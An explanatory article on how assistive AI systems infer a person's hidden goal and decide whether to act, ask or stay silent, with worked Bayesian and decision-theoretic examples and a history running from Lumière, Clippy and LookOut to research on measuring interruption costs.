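# Planning under uncertainty for assisting humans: how an AI plans when it must predict human actions it does not control

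## The decision an assistant faces when it cannot see what a person wants

Planning under uncertainty for assisting humans is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with machines, called assistants, that help a person whose goal they cannot observe. An assistant can watch the person and predict what they will do next, but it controls only its own actions. Researchers have built such assistants to suggest folders on a computer desktop, prompt people with dementia while they wash their hands, steer robot arms and, more recently, offer unrequested help on a screen. The planning methods come largely from operations research, and the models of human choice from psychology and economics.

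Suppose a cook wants to make either soup or salad but hasn't said which. An assistant could fetch stock for the soup or lettuce for the salad. Each time the cook acts, the assistant observes the action and updates its belief, which is its probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe (here, which dish the cook wants to make). It then predicts the cook's next action and chooses whether to help, ask or do nothing. The process repeats when the cook acts again.

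An assistant can choose to do nothing. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives its assistant an explicit "no operation" action for moments when no help is likely to be worthwhile. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers assistants built on language models, divides the choice into four options: stay silent, ask, assist with something the person can reject (a suggestion, a draft), or act outright. Its formula for the value of one step adds up the benefits and subtracts separate penalties for interruptions, questions, botched actions and lost privacy, without which an assistant could ask about everything. Interruption cost is the loss to the person, in time, attention or annoyance, when the assistant asks, speaks or acts at a given moment.

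### States, rewards and beliefs

To plan, a computer needs a description of the world that it can search. The usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for AI researchers. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The state is everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next, such as what is on the counter and whether the stove is lit. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and the action. The reward is a number for each action in each state, negative where the action costs something. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and planning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value V of a state s under the best policy satisfies

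V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where R is the reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and γ is a discount factor, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

In an MDP the effect of an action may be uncertain, but the current state never is. The kitchen assistant is worse off, since it sees the counter and not the goal. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding observations and the probability of each one, given the last action and the state it led to. The planner no longer knows the state, so it acts on its belief. This throws nothing away: Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once an agent has computed its belief correctly, no further detail about the past would raise the reward it can expect. A policy then becomes a rule from beliefs to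 actions. (Where the person's goal is the only hidden thing, Fern and colleagues speak of a hidden-goal MDP.)

A planner can treat a question like any other action. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, actions in general both change the world and bring information. A robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and one that drives on may crash and learn that the corridor is a dead end. The planner can therefore use the same scale to evaluate asking "soup or salad?" and going to the fridge.

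### From an action to a goal

Before the cook moves, soup and salad are equally likely. Then the cook takes a pot. Cooks who want soup do this with probability 0.8 and cooks who want salad with probability 0.2 (perhaps to boil an egg). Bayes' rule says how far the belief should move: the new belief in a goal is proportional to the old belief times the probability of the observed action under that goal. For goal g, action a and state s,

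P(g | a, s) = P(a | s, g) P(g) / Σ P(a | s, g′) P(g′)

with the sum running over all the goals g′. Soup gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and salad gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each by their sum gives a belief in soup of 0.8. In terms of odds, the pot has multiplied the odds on soup by four. A second action just as telling would multiply them by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 0.94. One pointing the other way would bring them back to even.

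The assistant can use the same belief to predict the cook's next action. Suppose the cook will now reach for either a ladle or a salad bowl, and the probability of the ladle is again 0.8 if the goal is soup and 0.2 if it is salad. Weighting these probabilities by its belief in each goal, the assistant predicts the ladle with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

People seem to reason about each other in much this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, and paused each animation to ask how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to one of the goals. When the dot went round the wall instead of taking the short cut, participants rated that goal less likely, as did a Bayesian model that assumed a roughly efficient planner.

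### The Boltzmann model

The 0.8 and the 0.2 have to come from somewhere. A rule that gives the probability of each action by the person, given the situation and the goal, is a human model, and Bayes' rule can do no better than the human model it works with. One could count what cooks have done in the past, but a newly installed assistant has no such record. The common way out is to assume that the person is competent and sometimes slips:

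P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g))

Here Q(s, a, g) is how well the person can expect to do by taking action a now and then pursuing goal g as well as possible, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the person. Under this model, called the Boltzmann model, better actions are exponentially more likely, but every action has some chance of being chosen. Fern and colleagues compute Q by solving the person's own task without the assistant, start from the resulting probabilities, and then correct them as the assistant observes the real person's actions.

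The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose the cook can fetch only a pot or a bowl, and that the pot saves one trip across the kitchen if the goal is soup, while the bowl saves one if the goal is salad. If a trip counts as one unit of reward, then β = ln 4, about 1.39, gives the example's probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With β at zero, the cook chooses at random and fetching the pot is no evidence of the goal. With β doubled, the odds of choosing the pot for soup are 16 to 1, and seeing the cook fetch it once raises the assistant's belief in soup from 0.5 to 0.94. So β largely determines how fast the assistant becomes confident about the goal. Its value is meaningful only relative to the units of reward, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. From choices alone, the assistant can therefore infer only the product of β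 and the rewards.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce supplied the core of the argument for an exponential, which Pitis (2026) rebuilds for sequential decisions in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Suppose the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. With three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c. The function that turns value differences into probability ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and if better actions are always more likely, only an exponential does that. The argument needs at least three actions, because with two, other increasing functions would also work. Luce meant to describe how people choose, but Pitis asks how an artificial agent ought to choose, so the newer theorem is not evidence that cooks behave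 this way.

The premise also fails when some actions are near-copies of each other. Pitis gives an example of eleven equally good replies, ten of them paraphrases of one another. The formula assigns those ten about 91 per cent of the probability. In the kitchen, if ten identical pots sit on the shelf beside one bowl and each pot counts as a separate action, the chance that the cook takes some pot rises to 0.98 if the cook wants soup, but also to 0.71 if the cook wants salad. Seeing the cook take a pot now moves the belief in soup only to 0.58, although nothing about the cook has changed. The designer has to group duplicates before applying the formula.

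### The person as part of the environment

With a human model in hand, the assistant can plan as if it were alone. When it puts stock on the counter, the next state it has to deal with is the one after the cook has responded, and the human model supplies the odds of each response. If the assistant takes action a in state s, the world moves to some intermediate state u, the person replies with action b, and the world moves on to s′. For a person with goal g, the transition probability that the assistant plans with is

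T(s′ | s, a, g) = Σ P(u | s, a) · P(b | u, g) · P(s′ | u, b)

summed over every intermediate state u and every reply b. The middle factor is the human model. It now sits among the laws of the kitchen, next to the rate at which water boils. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, state the general result, which they credit to Shah and colleagues (2020): once the person's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant is a POMDP with a single decision-maker. Any method for solving POMDPs then applies, at least in principle.

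An assistant that leaves out the middle factor can do harm even when it suggests the best plan for the task. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example. Going left earns a safe 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An inexperienced person acting alone takes the safe 0.5, but would pick at random if faced with the second choice. The assistant suggests the best plan, which is to go right both times, and the person follows each suggestion with probability α. The expected return is (1 − α)/2 + α². For a person who follows one suggestion in four, that is about 0.44, less than they would earn without help, because those who follow the first suggestion often ignore the second and pick at random. The advice helps only when α is above one half.

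Their remedy is to include the person's behavior in the MDP's transition probabilities. With probability α the person takes the suggested action, and otherwise they follow their own policy. If the assistant knows that policy and how often the person accepts suggestions, plans made in this MDP never leave the person worse off than having no advice. In simulations on a small grid where the assistant had to guess, overestimating how often the person would accept suggestions did the most harm.

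### Acting, asking and watching

In the kitchen example, the assistant believes with probability 0.8 that the cook is making soup. The right help is worth 10 to the cook, and the wrong help is worth −20 because it leaves stock all over the counter and wastes time. Asking a question subtracts 3. Doing nothing, with no later chance to help, is worth 0. Fetching the stock has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the cook answers truthfully, asking always leads to the right help, so it is worth 10 − 3 = 7.

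| Belief in soup | Fetch stock | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −5 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 8.2 | 7 | 0 |

At a belief of 0.8, the assistant is probably right about the soup, but it should still ask. For a belief p, fetching stock is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), which exceeds 7, the value of asking, only when p is above 0.9. This threshold depends on the penalty for wrong help and would rise to 0.95 if that penalty were 50 instead of 20. For this reason, Tang and colleagues warn against offering help whenever the probability that someone needs it passes a fixed cut-off, since the same probability can go with a harmless suggestion or a ruinous action.

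The gain from asking is called the value of information. It is how much better the assistant expects to do after learning something, before subtracting what it loses by asking. Here the answer raises the best the assistant can manage from 4 to 10, so it is worth 6, twice what the assistant loses by asking.

The assistant can also learn what the cook wants by watching. Suppose it can wait for exactly one more action before it must decide, and the cook will take either the ladle or the salad bowl. With probability 0.68 the cook takes the ladle, the belief rises to 0.94, and fetching stock is worth about 8.24. With probability 0.32 the cook takes the bowl, the belief falls back to 0.5, and the assistant asks, which is worth 7. The expected value is 0.68 × 8.24 + 0.32 × 7 = 7.84. If the delay to the cook reduces this by 0.5, watching is worth 7.34, which is still more than asking at once. So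 the assistant stays quiet for now. In the terms of Tang and colleagues, the value of silence includes the option to step in later.

Now suppose that every cook washes their hands at this point, so the next action would reveal nothing about what this cook wants. After watching, the assistant's belief would still be 0.8 and it would ask anyway, with 0.5 subtracted for the delay. Watching is therefore worth 6.5, which is 0.5 less than asking at once.

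Even an informative observation helps the assistant only if some possible result would change what the assistant does. Before the cook had touched anything, the odds were even, and watching one action would not have helped. Seeing a pot or a bowl would only have moved the assistant's belief to 0.8 one way or the other, and at 0.8 asking is still best.

### Why a person is harder to predict than a machine

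In one example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot that tries to go east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west. This probability is the same in every square and on every step, whatever the robot did before, so a designer can measure it once and rely on it.

Human mistakes are seldom independent, because people repeat them. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, imagine someone who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. Even when told that the goal is the office, the standard Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best route as a separate accident. They tested the model on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, and in all three kitchens it predicted the players' actions no better than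 chance. A model that put probabilities on whole policies, and so could learn a player's habits within a game of under three minutes, did nearly as well as one trained on other people's recorded games. The soup assistant could likewise mistake a habit for new evidence. If this cook always picks up a ladle after a pot, whatever the dish, the ladle gives no information about which dish the cook wants, and the belief should stay at 0.8. An assistant that raises it to 0.94 will fetch stock, which is worth only 4, when asking would have been worth 7.

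People also differ from one another. Fern and colleagues had participants cross a grid of rooms while an assistant opened doors for them. Some kept to a fixed path regardless of which doors it opened, while others were more flexible. A single β for everybody cannot represent this difference. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with learning what people value from their choices between pairs of AI outputs. It notes that standard methods treat β as a fixed measure of how noisy human choices are, and proposes varying it so that less trustworthy judgements count less.

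People sometimes change their minds. Baker and colleagues allowed for this by giving the goal some probability of switching after each action, and of their models this one best matched the participants' running judgements. This makes older evidence count for less. If the cook has a one-in-ten chance of switching dishes between actions, a belief of 0.8 in soup falls to 0.74 before the next action. A person may also not yet know what they want. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, warn that methods which assume noisily optimal choices can fail when people are still learning their own preferences. The Boltzmann formula by itself describes someone who fails to make the best choice, not someone who is still learning what the best choice is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps the formula but applies it to the person's current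 estimate of what is good, and assumes that this estimate converges on the truth over time.

Finally, people react to help. Fern and colleagues keep the planning simple by assuming that the person is oblivious to the assistant. But a real cook who notices that stock turns up whenever a pot comes out may start taking the pot out early as a signal, or may hide the pots. In either case, the assistant's own behaviour has changed the 0.8 it relies on, so later work treats the person as a second planner.

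## The 1990s: probability thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

In 1993 researchers at Microsoft began work on Lumière, a help system meant to infer what a spreadsheet user was trying to do and whether they would welcome help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how the team first checked whether people could do this job. Experts in a separate room watched the screen of someone working in Excel and typed advice, which appeared on a second monitor as the output of an "experimental" help system.

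The experts could often work out the person's goal, but they were usually unsure of it, and bad advice did harm. People took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts then concluded that they had guessed the goal correctly and sent more advice of the same kind, treating the effects of their own help as evidence about the person's goal. With practice they grew more cautious and began their advice with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

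### What Lumière inferred, and what Office 97 left out

Lumière used a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, to estimate whether a person needed help. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it, so observing one variable changes the probabilities of others. In Lumière's network, a person's expertise and the difficulty of the task affected the chance that they needed help, and needing help made a pause in typing more likely. Distraction also made a pause more likely, so a pause alone was weak evidence that the person needed help.

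As with the cook's actions, several clues together could be enough for Lumière to offer help. In one example, it did so after someone searched through several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

Older clues also had to count for less, so experts gave some clues a horizon, measured in seconds or in actions, during which they kept their full weight. After that, the weight decayed until the clue counted as if Lumière had never observed it.

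The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It computed a probability for each thing the person might need and a separate probability that they would like help right now. If the person typed a question, the prototype used the words in it to adjust the first set of probabilities. When the second probability passed a threshold the person had set, a small window offered advice. If the person ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the prototype did not offer the same advice again until the most likely topics changed. People could raise or lower the threshold with a slider in the window. Horvitz calls the slider a "volume control" for interruptions on his web page *Lumiere Project*.

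Most of this never reached customers. Microsoft had already shipped the analysis of typed questions in Office 95, and Office 97 added the Office Assistant, an animated character whose default form, a paperclip, became known as Clippy. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant used shallower models, though these covered as many as thousands of goals in each program. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not account for their competence. It used only a few recent, simple actions, and not even those when the user had typed a question. It also lacked the component that decided when to offer help unasked, so the Bayesian results appeared only when someone requested help.

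According to Horvitz, the unrequested tips came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added to make the character appear. He writes that the researchers worried it would distract people. In the best-known case, when someone typed "Dear" and a name in Word and pressed Return, the character offered to help write a letter.

Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, gives the product team's side in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. He calls the letter rule "the mistake", but he also thinks the artificial intelligence was inadequate for a product with so many commands, and he resented Horvitz's later complaint that Office had used too little of it. The 1998 paper is better evidence of what shipped, since it was written soon after the release and lists each omission. Sinofsky's doubt about scale is harder to dismiss, because Lumière had handled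 40 problems in one program and the paper gives no figures for how often people welcomed its unrequested advice. Probability thresholds therefore didn't cause Clippy's failure, but there is no evidence that they would have prevented it.

People tired of Clippy partly because it repeated itself. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians, cites a Microsoft engineer's remark that the Assistant was optimized for first-time use. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would turn it off by default, and it was no longer available from Office 2007 on, according to Tom's Hardware. A recent AI helper drew a similar complaint. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), four of ten people who played a game with the helper objected to its unrequested advice, mostly because it commented on every move and rarely because the advice was bad.

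### LookOut and the threshold for acting

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) set out the missing decision rule in full for another program, LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar software, Outlook. He used LookOut to show how a person and a machine might share the initiative, with either able to take the next step. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or schedule an appointment. If it acted, it searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the person to correct.

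The probability came from a text classifier, a linear support vector machine, which the team first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. LookOut kept learning from its owner. If the owner opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

That even split matters because the rule below depends on real probabilities. If only one message in ten calls for the calendar, a classifier trained on an even mix without correction will be far too confident. When it outputs a probability of 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1), the true probability is 0.25 (odds of 3 to 9). Training on the owner's own mail could reduce this error if the stored messages reflected the real mix.

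Let p be the probability that the person has the scheduling goal. There are four possible outcomes, since the assistant either acts or does nothing and the person either has the goal or does not. Horvitz gives each a utility u between 0 and 1. The expected utilities are

EU(act) = p · u(act, goal) + (1 − p) · u(act, no goal)

EU(nothing) = p · u(nothing, goal) + (1 − p) · u(nothing, no goal)

Plotted against p, each is a straight line. To find where they cross, write B for the benefit of acting when the person has the goal, u(act, goal) − u(nothing, goal), and C for the cost of acting when they do not, u(nothing, no goal) − u(act, no goal). The lines meet where pB = (1 − p)C, so the threshold is

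p\* = C / (B + C)

The assistant should act above p\* and do nothing below it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B, so someone who sets it directly at 0.8 is implicitly treating an unwanted action as four times as bad as a wanted action is good. LookOut let people enter either the utilities or the thresholds.

### Asking as a third option

A question adds two more outcomes, u(ask, goal) and u(ask, no goal), and a third line. Asking someone who doesn't want the service usually does less harm than opening a calendar over their work. For someone who does want it, being asked is a little worse than simply getting it. The line for asking then usually lies on top somewhere in the middle, and the same algebra, applied to neighbouring options, gives two thresholds. The assistant should start asking at

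p(ask) = [u(nothing, no goal) − u(ask, no goal)] / {[u(nothing, no goal) − u(ask, no goal)] + [u(ask, goal) − u(nothing, goal)]}

and should stop asking and simply act at

p(act) = [u(ask, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(ask, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(ask, goal)]}

The following utilities are invented for illustration. The last column is for someone absorbed in other work, who minds an unwanted interruption more.

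| | Goal | No goal | No goal, person absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

For someone who is not absorbed, p(ask) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 and p(act) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The lines for acting and doing nothing cross at 0.50, but this crossing no longer matters because asking is worth 0.75 at that point, while acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.60.

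For the absorbed person, p(ask) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 and p(act) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. At a probability of 0.4, the assistant would ask the first person and leave the second alone. At 0.7, it would ask the first person and act for the second. The threshold for acting is lower for the absorbed person because, in this example, the utility of an unwanted question fell by 0.3 and that of an unwanted action by only 0.2. If both had fallen by 0.2, the threshold would have stayed at 0.71. If the utility of an unwanted question fell below about 0.26, the assistant would never ask this person anything. It would do nothing below a probability of 0.56 and act above it.

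Someone in a rush, by contrast, loses more when the assistant does nothing about a goal they have. If u(nothing, goal) drops from 0.3 to 0.1 for the person who is not absorbed, the assistant starts asking at a probability of 0.22, and the threshold for acting stays at 0.71.

Tang and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of options. When every option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best choice can change only where the two highest lines cross. If each option that does more also has a slope at least as large as the one before it, a higher p never makes the assistant do less. In the table, the slopes are −0.6 for doing nothing, 0.1 for asking and 0.8 for acting.

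### Making wrong guesses cheaper

The calculation covers only some of Horvitz's twelve principles: consider uncertainty about the person's goal, take account of their attention, weigh benefits against drawbacks, and use dialogue to settle important doubts. Several others are meant to limit the harm from mistakes. People should be able to start or dismiss the service easily, an ignored offer should time out, and people should be able to refine whatever the assistant produces. When the assistant is uncertain, it should do less but do it correctly. For instance, when LookOut couldn't identify a day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. The remaining principles are to provide a worthwhile service, be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

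These design choices also affect the thresholds. If an unwanted calendar window were so easy to dismiss that u(act, no goal) rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the first person's threshold for acting would fall from 0.71 to 0.33, and the assistant would have almost nothing left to ask about. A designer can therefore let the assistant usefully act more often, with the same classifier, by making the window easier to dismiss.

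LookOut was also designed to offer help at the right moment. Horvitz's team recorded how long people spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service themselves. This delay rose with message length along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This is plausible, since people want to read an email before they deal with it, but the evidence is thin. The data came from what Horvitz calls "several users", and the published curve is fitted to a sample from one of them, with delays of up to about ten seconds. LookOut used a default delay based on these studies, and could replace it with one learned from its user.

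### What a one-step rule leaves out

Designers still use this work. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) draws on Horvitz's principles for chat interfaces, and some assistants built on language models apply the same kind of rule. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits research on shared initiative with the clearest early account of when an assistant should step in, but says the account covers only a single candidate service within a bounded interaction.

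Within those bounds, the rule treats each email as a separate decision. It gives doing nothing a fixed utility, as if the assistant would never get another chance to act. It therefore leaves out the value of waiting, which led the kitchen assistant to watch one more action before deciding. LookOut did wait, but it used a separate timing rule that did not account for what the assistant might learn in the meantime.

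*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a message delivery system that calculated how much more the information was worth now than when the person would eventually see it anyway. It then subtracted a penalty for the disruption to get the value of an alert. The paper also describes "bounded deferral", in which a device holds a message until a good moment but commits to delivering it before a deadline.

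The rule also leaves out the effect of an interruption on the person's patience. For the person who is not absorbed, at p = 0.4, asking is worth 0.74 and doing nothing 0.66, so the rule favours asking by 0.08. But there is a 0.6 chance that the person doesn't want the question. If each unwanted question reduces the value of all later help by more than 0.08 / 0.6, or about 0.13, because the person stops reading the offers or turns the assistant off, doing nothing is better. A designer could subtract this loss from u(ask, no goal), but would have to know its size, which changes as the person loses patience.

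The text editor in Hui and Boutilier's *Who's Asking For Help* (2006) suggested word completions and kept a belief about how frustrated and how needy the person was at the moment, as well as about lasting traits such as independence. In simulations with 36 types of person, choosing by expected utility clearly beat a fixed cut-off on the quality of suggestions for 17 types, roughly tied for 12 and did slightly worse for 7. For one highly independent type, the adaptive assistant scored −2.15 per step, which was much better than constant suggestions (−10.29) but worse than making no suggestions (0).

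The assistant still looked only one step ahead, and its formula for the person's next level of frustration left out its own interruptions. Hui and Boutilier expected much better results from planning over a whole sequence of decisions with a POMDP. In their pilot, four people copied sentences on an unfamiliar keyboard layout. Three liked constant suggestions best, but typing was fastest with no suggestions.

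## From 1999: measuring what an interruption costs

The threshold rules of the 1990s required a number for the harm done by an unwanted question, and LookOut's users had to enter that number themselves. In 1999 Horvitz and two colleagues at Microsoft described a way to manage alerts according to a person's attention. They built it into the Notification Platform, the message delivery system that weighed the value of each alert against the disruption it would cause. Over the next decade several groups tried to measure that disruption.

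### Asking people for a price

Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, put the cost in dollars. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a particular kind of interruption, such as a phone call, while in a particular state of attention. Since the assistant cannot see the state of attention directly, it averages the prices over its belief:

expected cost of interruption D = Σ P(A | E) · u(D, A)

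Here A is a state of attention, E is the evidence so far, and u(D, A) is the price. Suppose someone would pay nothing to avoid a call when idle, $1 when fairly busy and $4 when concentrating, and the assistant gives these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The call's expected cost is then $1.10. If the prices for a small, silent window on the screen are $0, $0.10 and $0.50, its expected cost is $0.13. A message worth $0.50 to the person right now should therefore appear in the window.

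The first Notification Platform used a handwritten model of attention, but Horvitz and Apacible learned one from recordings. They filmed office workers over the shoulder. Each worker then watched the film and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. Software cut the recording into two-second pieces and matched each piece with what the computer had logged, including typing, changes of program, nearby conversation, gaze direction and calendar meetings.

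Two people each supplied five hours of recordings. The model predicted the correct level in 73 per cent of the test pieces for one person and 64 per cent for the other, compared with 53 and 37 per cent for always guessing the most common level. These figures probably overstate how accurate the model would be on a recording from a new day, because the researchers chose the test pieces at random from the same recordings as the training data. The first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 pieces, so each level lasted about a minute and a half on average, and almost every test piece had neighbours in the training data with the same label.

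Models trained on one of two people and tested on the other were 28 and 32 per cent accurate, worse than guessing. Pooling data from three people, including these two, raised accuracy to 55 and 66 per cent. An assistant may therefore need hours of labels from a new person before it can predict with much accuracy when not to interrupt them.

*Bayesphone* (2005) applied the same pricing to phones. People tagged the meetings in their calendars as low, medium or high cost, and said how much they would pay to avoid a call during each kind. Dollar amounts are convenient because a designer can compare them directly with the value of a message. But nobody in Horvitz and Apacible's study paid anything, and the study did not compare the prices with what people did when a real call came. Someone who says in advance that they would pay $4 to avoid a call may be glad they took it.

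### Predicting bad moments from office sensors

Another way is to ask people how interruptible they are while they work, then look for signs that predict their answers. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, put cameras and microphones in the offices of four university administrators and collected 602 hours of recordings. A computer prompted the occupants at random times, about twice an hour, to rate their interruptibility from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "highly non-interruptible". They were present for 672 prompts, and for 32 per cent of those they gave a 5 or were too busy to answer.

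To find out how well a human could do, the researchers showed 40 other people the 15 or 30 seconds before a request and had them guess the rating, as if they had just walked in and were deciding whether to interrupt. On the full scale the viewers did barely better than chance, but they could tell a 5 from every other rating 76.9 per cent of the time. Half of all their guesses rated the occupant as more interruptible than the occupant had reported, and only 19 per cent rated the occupant as less interruptible. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that people who want to interrupt tend to see others as available. A designer who sets an interruption cost by intuition could easily make the same mistake.

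Assistants on the project watched the recordings and noted 24 things that a sensor might detect, such as whether the door was open or a guest was sitting down. A decision tree built on these notes separated the 5s from the rest with 82.4 per cent accuracy. Always answering "not a 5" would have scored 68 per cent, so the tree removed a little under half of the errors. Predictions based only on whether anyone in the room was talking were 75.9 per cent accurate. A decision tree still matched the human viewers when it used only the time of day, the notes on phone, keyboard and mouse use, and, in place of the notes on talking, a crude sound detector run on the real audio.

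That is a cheap and fairly good detector of bad moments to interrupt, at least for four people with similar jobs who nearly always kept their doors open. But the rating doesn't account for the purpose of the interruption. An administrator on the phone may want no visitors and still be pleased if the assistant brings up the file the caller is asking about. Fogarty and colleagues meant their estimates to be weighed against the importance of each message, which a microphone does not measure.

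### Waiting for a break in the work

If an interruption is more disruptive at some moments than at others, an assistant may be able to reduce the disruption by waiting a few seconds. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, tested this with 12 people who planned routes, edited documents and sorted email. They had earlier used pupil size to track mental effort during each task, and found that effort was lower at some boundaries between subtasks than at others. In route planning, the best moment to interrupt was after the person had finished the second route and before they chose the shorter one, and the worst was between recalling a number and typing it into a table.

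An experimenter watched each person's screen remotely and interrupted them with a news article at the best moment, the worst moment or a random one. The resumption lag, which is the time people took to resume their work after closing the article, averaged 2.06 seconds when the interruption came at the best moment, 6.69 at the worst and 5.66 at random. Interruptions at the best moments were also the least annoying, but by a smaller and statistically weaker margin. People were happiest when nobody interrupted them.

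Few offices have equipment for measuring pupils, so Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, predicted the lag from the structure of the task. Lags were longer at boundaries deep inside a subtask, where the person had to keep something in mind, or before a difficult step. These three features explained 26 per cent of the variation. On two new tasks with 12 new people, a model using them put 53 per cent of the lags in the right class (low, medium or high). Always predicting "low" would have been right for 47 per cent, a stricter baseline than the one-in-three chance level used in the paper. The model was better at ranking the lags, which averaged about 0.5 seconds where it predicted a low cost, 1.0 for medium and 1.7 for high.

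This required someone to describe each task by hand. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) removed that step with a program that looks for breaks in the stream of clicks, keystrokes and window changes. It sorts breaks into three sizes. Leaving a programming task for a media player is a coarse break, moving to another source file is medium, and going from editing code to compiling it is fine. An application with a notification to deliver specifies which size of break to wait for and how long to wait. If no suitable break comes in time, the notification goes out anyway.

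One of the settings makes Oasis look for the coarsest break before the deadline, so it has to decide whether to interrupt at the current break or wait for a coarser one. Suppose a medium break arrives with 50 seconds left. Oasis looks up how often a coarse break has followed a medium one within 50 seconds, and waits if that proportion is above a fixed threshold. The weakness of a fixed threshold, as in the 1990s, is that the right threshold depends on the costs. If an interruption costs 1 at a coarse break, 2 at a medium break and 4 when the deadline forces it, and no other break is likely, waiting is better only if the probability of a coarse break is above two thirds. If the forced interruption cost 2.5, the probability would only need to be above one third.

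### Lost time and mistakes

The resumption lag is an attractive measure of disruption because researchers can time it without having to question anyone. Errors are the other obvious measure. Iqbal and Bailey cite a 2006 study by Bailey and Konstan in which people interrupted in the middle of a task took up to 27 per cent longer and made up to twice as many errors. But errors are harder to include in a general model, and Iqbal and Bailey left them out of their study of task structure because it is difficult to say what counts as an error in creative work such as video editing, or how long after an interruption a mistake can still be blamed on it.

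The measured loss depends greatly on the setting. Laboratory lags last seconds, while the field studies that Iqbal and Bailey cite in the Oasis paper put recovery at 10 to 25 minutes. Laboratory participants were told to get back to work as quickly as possible, and office workers usually aren't. The ranking of moments may also differ between the laboratory and the office. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* found that lags in real offices were longer at moments when people switched applications, even though people find interruptions more acceptable then. Perhaps someone who has just finished a piece of work feels free to take their time. In that case a long lag can mean that the interruption did little harm, and a planner that treats every second of it as a loss will avoid some of the best moments to interrupt.

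### Whose cost counts?

All these measures concern the person alone. But an assistant often interrupts because it needs something, and the answer may help both of them. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009), in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, built a game to study this case. A person and a computer assistant each chase their own moving goal on a board of 36 squares, and each catch adds 10 points to a shared score. The person can see both goals. The assistant sees its own goal only at the start, so it becomes less certain where the goal is with every turn. Once per game, it can ask the person for the goal's location. If the person agrees, the assistant learns the location and both of them lose a turn.

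Planning for both players at once is intractable in general. Kamar and colleagues got round this by noting that, except when one asks and the other replies, each player simply pursues its own goal. The assistant can therefore solve two separate problems and add up the differences:

expected benefit = [U(person, interrupted) − U(person, left alone)] + [U(assistant, told) − U(assistant, not told)]

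Each U is the number of points that player can expect from then on. The first bracket is the interruption cost, now measured in points, and the second is the value of information to the assistant. Because the assistant doesn't know where its goal is, it averages the second bracket over the goal's possible locations. If the total is positive, the assistant asks.

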